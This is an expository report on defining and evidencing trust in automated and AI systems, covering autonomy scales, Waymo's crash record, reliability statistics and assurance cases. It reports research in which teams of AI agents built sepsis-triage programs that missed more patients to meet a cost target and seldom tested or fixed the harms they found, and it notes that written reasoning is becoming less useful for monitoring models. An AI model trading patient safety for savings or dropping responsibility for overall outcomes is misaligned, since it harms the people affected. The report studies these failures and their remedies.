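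A common definition of trust makes sense only if trust is similar enough in different settings. Hopko and Mehta cite some evidence that it isn't: a general questionnaire about automation and one about robots captured different perceptions of trust. But the questionnaires had different questions, so the result does not show that trust itself differs. A better test would give the same questions to pilots, drivers, nurses and grid operators. If the answers formed the same groups in all four settings, researchers could keep the shared definition and adjust only the measures. If nurses' answers formed quite different groups from pilots', the case for separate vocabularies would be much stronger.

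## Why one definition does not fit the range of systems

The machines people are asked to trust vary as much as the settings. In the pasteurisation experiments that shaped early research, volunteers supervised controllers with one known job. Each controller behaved consistently unless the experimenters introduced a fault. Faults soon affected the plant's performance, and the volunteers could switch to manual control. Few AI-enabled systems meet all these conditions.

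Six differences between systems matter most for trust:

- how much the system decides without a person;
- whether a person can step in, and how quickly they would have to;
- how wide its range of tasks is;
- whether it changes after someone has approved it;
- how far anyone can understand its workings;
- whether it works alone or with other machines.

Máté and colleagues found that researchers stress different properties of autonomous systems: delegated responsibility, reduced monitoring, opacity and adaptation. These correspond to four of the six differences. The other two, the range of tasks and the number of machines, are not among the properties they found, though language-model agents make both important.

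A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. A rule-based autopilot acts alone but is easy to explain, while an image-reading model that only advises a doctor is hard to explain.

### Two scales of autonomy

The usual scale of automation for cars has six levels and comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of transport engineers.

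| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most, warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional | Drives, under certain conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
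| 4 | High | Drives under certain conditions, and reaches a safe state by itself if something goes wrong | Need not do anything |
| 5 | Full | The same, wherever a person could drive | Need not do anything |

The level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so one car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in town. It also describes the role the designers expect a person to play, whether or not the person plays it. The San Antonio driver was still using a Level 2 system when he was looking at his screen instead of the road.

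The SAE scale does not measure how well a feature drives. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. SAE International has no Level 2+. The driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road however well the car drives, and a driver who takes the plus sign to mean otherwise is overtrusting the car. The scale also excludes automatic emergency braking because the feature acts only for a moment, though drivers may well depend on it.

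For machines in general, researchers still use the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank set out in 1978. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, reproduce them in roughly this form:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
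6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

On this scale, the Patriot was at level 5 in semi-automatic mode and level 6 in automatic mode. But level 6 covers a veto period of any length. A system that gives a missile crew ten seconds to stop a launch is at the same level as one that gives a pharmacist a day to stop an automatic order, although the crew has much less chance of catching a mistake.

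The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the scale's single dimension, which implies that more automation means less human control. He prefers to rate the two separately. A modern camera can rate high on both because it sets the focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer override either.

Neither scale covers whether a system changes after approval, whether anyone understands it, or whether it works in a team. Gao and colleagues' scale for the capabilities of AI agents does include learning and teamwork, but it adds another meaning to the same level numbers. "Level 4" can now mean a car that needs no driver, a computer that only makes a suggestion, or a language-model agent that learns by itself, so a contract or regulation that uses the phrase has to name the scale.

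### What people trust in five systems

The table describes typical versions of five systems, but individual products differ. For example, some hospitals let software act on scans before a doctor sees them.

| | Rule-based autopilot | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Driverless taxi (Level 4) | Image-reading model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | How to hold the course and height the pilot sets | Steering and speed, under supervision | All the driving within its service area | Nothing, if a doctor reviews each result | Which steps to take towards a goal |
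| Can a person step in? | Yes, usually with time to spare | Yes, but often within seconds | A passenger can do little more than request a stop | Yes, before treatment | Only if it pauses for approval or someone is watching |
| Range of tasks | Narrow | Narrow, on varied roads | One job, in varied traffic | Narrow | Very wide |
| Changes after approval | Seldom | Through software updates | Through software updates | Between versions | Between versions, and as its memory grows |
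| Can anyone explain it? | Engineers can trace its rules | In part | In part | Only roughly | Only roughly |
| Works with other machines | Other aircraft systems | Other systems in the car | A fleet | Hospital software | Software tools, and sometimes other agents |

The pilot trusts that the engineers' rules suit the flight and that the autopilot follows them. The assumptions of older research hold best for autopilots, but even their failures are not always visible. If a pilot selects the wrong mode, the autopilot can follow its rules and still fly the aircraft towards the ground, and there may be no warning because no part has broken.

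A driver with Level 2 assistance trusts the car to steer and keep its distance, but should not trust it to detect every hazard. The assumption that failures are visible does not hold here, because a car that has failed to detect a stopped vehicle looks the same from the driver's seat as one that has detected it and is about to brake.

The passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take over. (*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) classifies Waymo's taxis as Level 4.) Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence does not apply, because the passenger's driving skill is irrelevant once the taxi has set off. The passenger's main decision is whether to get in, and that decision depends partly on trust in the company that runs the taxis.

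A single definition of trust does not fit both cases. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable even without monitoring or control. A taxi passenger needs that willingness, but a Level 2 driver who acts on it is misusing the car.

A radiologist who uses an image-reading model trusts that patterns from earlier patients apply to the current one. Failures such as missed tumours are hard to see. *On the Establishment of Trust* (Lipps and Sinthungu, 2026) argues that AI undermines three assumptions on which engineers base trust: determinism, transparency and verifiability. For image-reading models, the argument is least convincing on determinism, since a fixed model will normally give the same result for the same scan. However, its result for a slightly different scan is hard to predict. The paper cites research in which small, carefully chosen changes to the input made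 highly accurate models fail.

The assumption of a known task does not hold for a language-model agent. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop in which it observes its surroundings, reasons, acts, and updates its memory. It can use other software and put together sequences of actions that nobody planned. A hospital manager who asks an agent to clear a backlog of referrals is trusting it with every step it might take, including steps the manager never considered, such as cancelling appointments. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the contract has to cover what the agent must not do as well as what it should achieve.

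Errors can also accumulate over many steps. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right and mistakes go uncorrected, a 20-step job succeeds about 82 percent of the time and a 100-step job about 37 percent. If the agent corrects four out of five of its mistakes, the success rate for the 100-step job rises to about 82 percent. A user who has only seen an agent do short jobs well therefore knows little about how it will do long ones.

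### How far anyone can explain a model

One of Lee and See's three bases of trust is process, or how a machine works. An engineer can explain to a pilot how an autopilot works, but even the makers of a large language model have trouble explaining how it reaches an answer.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's Claude models, used to aim mainly to explain their mechanisms in full. This has proved difficult, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

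Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less useful way to monitor it. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The two teams' decisions do not prove that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of present safety problems, which would justify a change of priorities even if the older goal were within reach. Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an older image model, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in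 the last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the design, they could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of them.

Even if Cammarata is right, understanding a model's neurons is not enough. A hospital also needs to know what the model will do with an unusual patient, and someone who understands every neuron may still be unable to predict that, just as a mechanic with a complete parts list may not know how an engine will run in extreme cold. For now, people have to base their trust in large models mostly on past performance and on confidence in the makers.

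### When an update makes experience out of date

Past performance is a weaker basis for trust if the system has since changed. An update that improves the machine can still make the person and machine perform worse together.

An image-reading model might get 90 of 100 scans right, with all ten errors in patients with metal implants. A radiologist who has learned this checks those ten scans and corrects them, so all 100 final results are right. An update then raises the model's score to 93. The new version gets seven of the ten implant scans right but makes four new errors in ordinary scans. The radiologist still checks the implant scans and corrects the three remaining errors there, but accepts the four new ones, so the number of correct final results falls from 100 to 96 even though the model's own score has risen.

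How much an operator should rely on experience with the old version depends on what changed. Suppose a grid adviser gave 90 good recommendations and 10 bad ones before an update, and 6 good and 4 bad since. Counting them all equally gives a success rate of 96/110, or 87 percent. Ignoring the old version gives 60 percent, based on only ten cases. Counting each old case as a tenth of a new one gives 15/20, or 75 percent. If the engineers only changed the colours on the screen, 87 percent is the best estimate. If they replaced the model, the old record should count for little, but an operator who is shown only a new version number can't know which change they made.

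Regulators face the same problem. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that most conventional methods assume engineers can fully specify a system's requirements before it goes into operation. Most standards then move from requirements to design to testing before release. This approach does not suit a system whose functions change as it works, so Chance and colleagues want monitoring and certification to continue during operation.

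Lipps and Sinthungu go further and consider one-time certification inadequate for AI in general, which seems too broad. If a hospital uses a fixed model on the same scanners and the same kinds of patients, the original evidence can remain valid for years, though someone has to check that those conditions still hold. A language-model agent with a memory is a much harder case, because its behavior may change within a week without any update.

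### Trust in a part and trust in the whole

People may trust one component of a system or the system as a whole, and trust in one component can spread to others. A driver who finds a car's lane-keeping excellent may assume its emergency braking is just as good. Participants in a study by Biswas and colleagues similarly carried their expectations of an AI assistant from one task to the next.

Whether one function's failure is a reason to doubt another depends on what the two have in common. If both use the same camera and one fails in fog, the driver has good reason to doubt the other in fog. If they share only a manufacturer, the failure is much weaker evidence against the other.

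A trustworthy component can also be part of an untrustworthy system. Al-Refai and colleagues argue that in critical engineering, trustworthiness is not a fixed property of a model or an isolated component. For example, a model might find 95 percent of the tumours in the scans it receives. If the hospital's software fails to send it one scan in 20, the system finds only about 90 percent, and a doctor who knows only the model's score will overestimate how many tumours the system finds.

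Conversely, an operator could sensibly distrust a model but trust the output of the system that contains it. Suppose a language model proposes switching plans for a power grid, and 20 of every 100 are unsafe. A separate rule-based program tests every plan against the limits of the power lines. It passes all the safe plans and blocks 19 of the 20 unsafe ones, so about 99 percent of the plans that reach the operator are safe.

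If a questionnaire mentions only "the system", two operators might give different scores because one was thinking of the language model and the other of the approved plans. Researchers can avoid this by naming the component in the question and asking separately about the company or hospital responsible for it.

### From one agent to a team

A team of agents might seem safer than a single agent because each one is another chance to catch a mistake. If nine agents each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a danger, at least one would notice it 99.8 percent of the time.

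*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with individual agents in 12 tasks. Teams could be better at the work but less *aligned*, meaning that they kept less closely to the ethical standards the developer had trained the models to follow.

In one task from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to work with, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

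No program could meet both goals. Even one that treated only the 27 sepsis patients would cost $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They usually repeated each arrangement about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop there, at 3 points, while the other models had drops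 of 12 to 17. Neither a safety test of one agent nor a test of the same team on the other task would have predicted these results.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in a team tended to keep to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on patient data, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix the harm once they found it. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

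This analysis cannot establish cause by itself because the researchers did not control the behaviours directly and used a language model to identify them in the transcripts. The behaviours also explained the gap less well in the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it in only one model.

The evidence on remedies is stronger because the researchers did control those. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought even the worst team runs back into the range of single agents. On the news task with Opus 4.6, it only partly closed the gap.

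All the models came from one company, and both programming tasks forced a choice between safety and a business goal, so the results may not hold for teams that face no such conflict. But other evidence suggests the difficulty is not limited to Claude. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared a resource. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Those agents worked for different people, however, so they may have failed for different reasons.

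Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results, and less well as equals. But a strict hierarchy can also cause problems. The nine-agent team had a manager who gave each programmer a defined piece of work, and this division of labour was part of the problem. A hospital that has approved a single agent should therefore test any team of agents separately, with the roles and lines of responsibility the team will have in use.

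### Whether AI systems are machines like any others

If trust in AI comes down to safe, reliable use for the intended purpose, as Assaad holds, many of the complications above are secondary.

There is a good case for this view. People have long depended on things they could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and this was reasonable because they could see its effects. Software updates and systems with many components are older than modern AI. If a hospital knew that a team of AI agents would do a job safely 9,999 times in 10,000, it would have little practical need to understand their neurons.

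Such a figure can be hard to know because it has to refer to a particular set of tasks, version and arrangement of machines. An autopilot has all three, as does a fixed image-reading model with a narrow use, so Assaad's view suits them well. A general-purpose agent may have none of them. Its "intended purpose" can be whatever a user types, so its record on past tasks may be weak evidence of how it will perform on the next one.

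An organisation can make the agent more like an ordinary machine by restricting it. A grid company could limit its agent to proposing switching plans, keep the same version for a year, and put a rule-based checker between the agent and the switches. Reliability in intended use would then be a sensible standard again. But the company would lose some of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive, and each restriction it later lifted would make its earlier test results less relevant.

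## How much evidence safety-critical use demands

A safety-critical system should fail so rarely that people learn little about its failure rate from ordinary use. A hospital can discover within days that a scheduling program gets one booking in 20 wrong, but after a year it can't tell whether a ventilator's controller will stop once in a million hours or once in ten million. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when building a bridge was often easier than knowing how much weight it could support.

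### The rule of three

Suppose engineers test a system *n* times, and each test has the same chance *p* of failure, whatever happened in the others. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, they can set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
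- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. This means that if the true rate were higher, 1,000 tests would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is lower. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

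The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation regulators generally want an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. One unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years, and 10,000 units would take 34 years.

The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a fleet of cars drives 100 million miles without a certain kind of crash, but only 1 million of those miles are in heavy rain. The bound is 3 crashes per 100 million miles overall but 3 per million in heavy rain, which is 100 times as high.

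### Kalra and Paddock's estimate

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the US research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Road crashes in the US were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

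A fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only about a 9 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take about 11 billion miles to record enough deaths to tell the two rates apart. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars into public use.

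### Waymo's record on city streets

Ten years later, Waymo has driven about that far. By June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But the 275-million-mile figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo does not compare death rates because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

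Less severe crashes are more common, so Waymo can compare those. Its figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. They imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Even with a count of only three, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, well below 58.

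A biased benchmark would be a more serious problem. Waymo increases the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, estimates that people do not report 32 percent of them to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin. The Austin result probably comes from relatively few miles, because Waymo opened its service there to the public only in 2025.

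The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been much safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. The reduction varies by type of crash, however. Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and the cities it covers get little snow. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

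The average also pools many versions of the software. As Waymo explains, dividing the miles among versions would make the statistics less powerful, but pooling them leaves the safety of the newest version uncertain. Between March and June 2026, the fleet drove roughly 4 million miles a week. If every car switched to a new version, the fleet would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury, or nearly four weeks, to show that the new version was no worse than human drivers on that measure. To show that it was as good as the earlier versions, which had about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles, the fleet would need about 270 million such miles, or well over a year. Waymo would probably have replaced the software again by then. The company therefore uses other methods, including simulation, to evaluate each version before release.

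### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo expanded its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or done both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

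The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, a car also tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department stressed that the incidents had recurred despite the corrective actions taken after those in May, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It was still working on a remedy when it filed a recall over the closed lanes later that month, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving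 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

These incidents are compatible with Waymo's good record on city streets. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Even if it included them, it would not have counted the autumn incidents, which caused no collisions or injuries, because a crash rate reflects dangerous driving only after it causes a crash.

Eleven incidents without a collision are not very reassuring. With so few cases, the exact formula is better than the 3/*n* approximation, and it gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about 24 percent, or almost one in four such incidents. Construction workers in a closed lane have no protection from a car that misclassifies the lane as open, so the department had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

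The seven cars in May also show why a fleet's miles are not independent tests. All the cars use much the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, others are likely to misread it too. The same mistake by a human driver is much weaker evidence about how the next driver will do. Fleet failures can therefore come in clusters, and a long clean record may only mean that the fleet has not yet encountered the conditions that cause a cluster.

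A software fix needs its own evidence. The US regulator is also investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Showing that either update was useless would require knowing how many closures or buses the cars met before and after it.

Engineers can get such evidence much faster by testing the unusual condition directly. A car might drive for weeks without meeting a closed lane, but engineers could stage 3,000 closures on a test track. If the car never entered a closed lane, the upper bound would be one entry per 1,000 closures. The result would apply only to closures like the staged ones, so the engineers would have to vary the cones, lighting, weather and surrounding traffic.

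### What an operator can learn from experience

An operator usually has far less evidence than a company with a fleet. Suppose one system fails once in 10,000 uses and another once in 1,000. Over 1,000 uses, the first has a 90 percent chance of no failures (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the second has a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An operator who has used one of them 1,000 times without a failure therefore has only weak evidence that it is the safer one, even though the safer system fails a tenth as often as the other.

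Experience can also mislead in the other direction. About one operator in ten will see the better system fail at least once in 1,000 uses, and may trust it less than a colleague who has used the worse system and been lucky. Both have reasoned sensibly, but from too small a sample.

As in the helicopter example, someone who sees reports from many operators can learn much more than a single operator can, but only if the operators notice the failures, report them and work under similar conditions. An operator's own experience can still reveal common faults, such as a sensor that works poorly in fog, but it cannot establish that catastrophic failures are rare enough.

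### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three does not account for what people knew about a system before testing it. *Bayesian* methods include this knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned before the new evidence arrives. Suppose a regulator knows that a system is one of the two above, but not which. The table shows how sure the regulator should be that the system is the better one after a run of uses without failure.

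| Confidence beforehand | After 1,000 uses | After 5,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 91% |
| 50% | 71% | 99% |
| 95% | 98% | More than 99.9% |

After 1,000 uses, the regulator's conclusion still depends mostly on the prior, but after 5,000 even a sceptic should be fairly confident. Tests for catastrophic failures rarely provide that much evidence. Suppose a system fails either once in a billion hours or once in 10 million. Running it for 100,000 hours without a failure would raise a regulator's confidence in the lower rate from 50 percent to only about 50.2 percent, so almost all the confidence has to come from other evidence.

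Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, made this argument in 1993. If a system has run for *T* hours without failing, and the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

Under the formula, a system with a clean record has only a 50 percent chance of getting through another period of the same length without a failure. The chance for a further period one-tenth as long is about 91 percent, so a regulator could expand the system's use cautiously, approving it in small steps and stopping if a failure occurs. Whether a 9 percent risk is acceptable depends on what the failure would do.

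Prior evidence can come from earlier versions of a system, component tests, mathematical proofs or simulation. For example, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant to the rate of deaths, which Waymo has driven too few real miles to measure. But human drivers' crashes are a poor guide to mistakes that mainly a machine would make, such as driving between cones into a construction zone.

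The prior can also reflect wishful thinking. A developer who starts out 95 percent sure will need little further evidence, as the table shows. In 2019, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a stricter method for driverless cars. The regulator and developer agree only on a few limited claims, such as a 90 percent chance that the car meets a certain target. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits those claims. This prevents the developer from adding optimistic assumptions unnoticed, but somebody still has to justify the 90 percent figure.

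### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a way to justify such a judgment. It sets out a *claim* about a system, the *evidence* for it, and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim. Tate writes that a developer needs a separate case for each decision, since permission to use a test range requires less evidence than permission to carry the public. Kshirsagar's *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* describes how the practice is spreading from nuclear power and aerospace to medical devices and autonomous vehicles.

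In a small, invented case for a driverless taxi, the claim might be that the taxi enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it meets on the freeways where it operates. The argument is that the taxi recognises closures, stays out of them even when avoiding something else, and will continue to do so after updates.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises closed lanes | It entered none of 3,000 staged closures | The tests may not have included rain or badly spaced cones |
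| It stays out while avoiding other hazards | It stayed out in simulations where a lorry swerved towards it | Real lorries may move differently |
| Updates do not change this | Engineers repeat both tests on every version | Changes to the maps or sensors could matter too |

The main advantage over a bare test result is that a reader can see where the reasoning might fail. Without the second step, for example, one of the faults behind the May incidents could go unnoticed despite 3,000 perfect results on a quiet test track.

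The main weakness is that people write these cases to support a conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that this encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. For example, a team that has to show its taxi avoids closed lanes may stage the kinds of closure the taxi already handles well.

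The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the case largely as paperwork and missed the dangers that led to the fire. The aircraft's record had discouraged people from looking for a rare fault when they should have been looking for one.

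Several remedies try to make assurance cases more critical:

- Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, and look for ways it could cause harm.
- John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose listing the reasons a claim might be false and increasing confidence only as engineers eliminate them. The last column of the table is a simple version of this.
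- Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* also requires authors to record and answer such objections, and to explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim.
- Independent reviewers can look for objections that the developers missed or preferred not to raise.
- Developers can update the case during operation, so that each entry into a closed lane counts as evidence against the claim.

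These remedies should help, but researchers have little experimental evidence of how much. A list of objections is useful only if it includes the important ones, and a team that has never thought of a rolling police roadblock will not list it. Independent reviewers may think of more possibilities, but they may hesitate to criticize the case if the developer is paying them. Updating the case during operation can reveal unforeseen problems, though only after the public has been exposed to them.

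### Certification and learned components

For conventional software, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each part of the code to a requirement, and check that their tests exercise all the code. Certifiers judge mainly whether the engineers have done this rigorously enough. They do not rely on a measured failure rate, and they do not usually require billions of hours of testing.

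This process does not guarantee safety, because software that perfectly matches its requirements can still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft, and 346 people died in the crashes. The software largely did what its requirements specified, but those requirements allowed it to act on false readings from a single sensor.

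Learned components make the process difficult to apply. Nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers train a model on examples. The model consists of millions of numbers or more, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. Checking that tests exercise all the code does not help much either, because a single picture can exercise nearly all of it. A test suite could achieve full coverage and still leave out the pictures that the model gets wrong.

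A learned model's answers are also hard to predict for inputs that engineers have not tested. Kshirsagar reports that across five safety-critical benchmarks, average accuracy fell by 18 to 41 percentage points when the inputs contained noise, blur, bad weather or digital distortion. A certificate based on tests with clean images would be a poor guide to performance in those conditions.

Assaad argues that some benchmarks will have to change to accommodate autonomous and AI-enabled systems. One option is to accept statistical evidence about the learned component and reduce the harm it can do. Suppose two components each fail once in 100,000 hours, and an accident happens only if both fail in the same hour. If their failures are independent, an accident should happen about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could check each component's failure rate with 300,000 hours of testing without a failure,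 which 100 units could complete in about four months.

However, independence is a strong assumption. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers working separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Two models trained on similar pictures may well fail on the same inputs too. Pairing a learned model with a simple rule-based check is more promising, because the two are less likely to fail for the same reason and engineers can certify the check by conventional methods.

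Chance and colleagues recommend combining evidence from different methods, such as mathematical modelling and testing. They also point out that, for verifying a system while it operates, it is still an unsolved problem how to design the *oracle*, the part of a monitor that determines whether the system's behaviour is correct. An oracle is fairly easy to design if the rule is to keep a vessel's pressure below a limit, but much harder for a taxi that must stay out of closed lanes, because the monitor would have to recognise every closed lane reliably, which is already a large part of the taxi's own task.

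## Turning definitions into requirements and tests

A grid company buying an AI adviser might write in the contract that "operators must trust it", but nobody can test that requirement unless the company also specifies which operators and emergencies it covers, what the operators should do with the advice, and how often they must get it right. Standards bodies, an aviation regulator and military laboratories have tried to define trust or trustworthiness more precisely, but most list good qualities or practices without setting a level that a system must reach.

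### Official definitions of trustworthiness

In its voluntary risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control (*AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, 2023).

NIST expects developers to balance these characteristics, but the list sets no minimum for any of them. Two grid companies could both say they had followed the framework, even if one chose an adviser that explains its plans clearly and the other chose one that explains them badly but finds safe plans more often. The list is more useful as a reminder of what to check. For example, a company that has tested an adviser's accuracy may have forgotten to check whether an attacker could feed it false readings.

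The list may also change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) was still under revision in August 2026. In a July 2025 plan, the White House had told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those topics have little to do with operating power lines within their limits, but a contract that cites the framework should still name the version.

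ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terms, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This is a good template for a requirement because it helps the writer name a stakeholder, an expectation and a method of checking. But it sets no minimum for the expectations. If a company expected an adviser to be right only half the time, an adviser that verifiably met that expectation would count as trustworthy.

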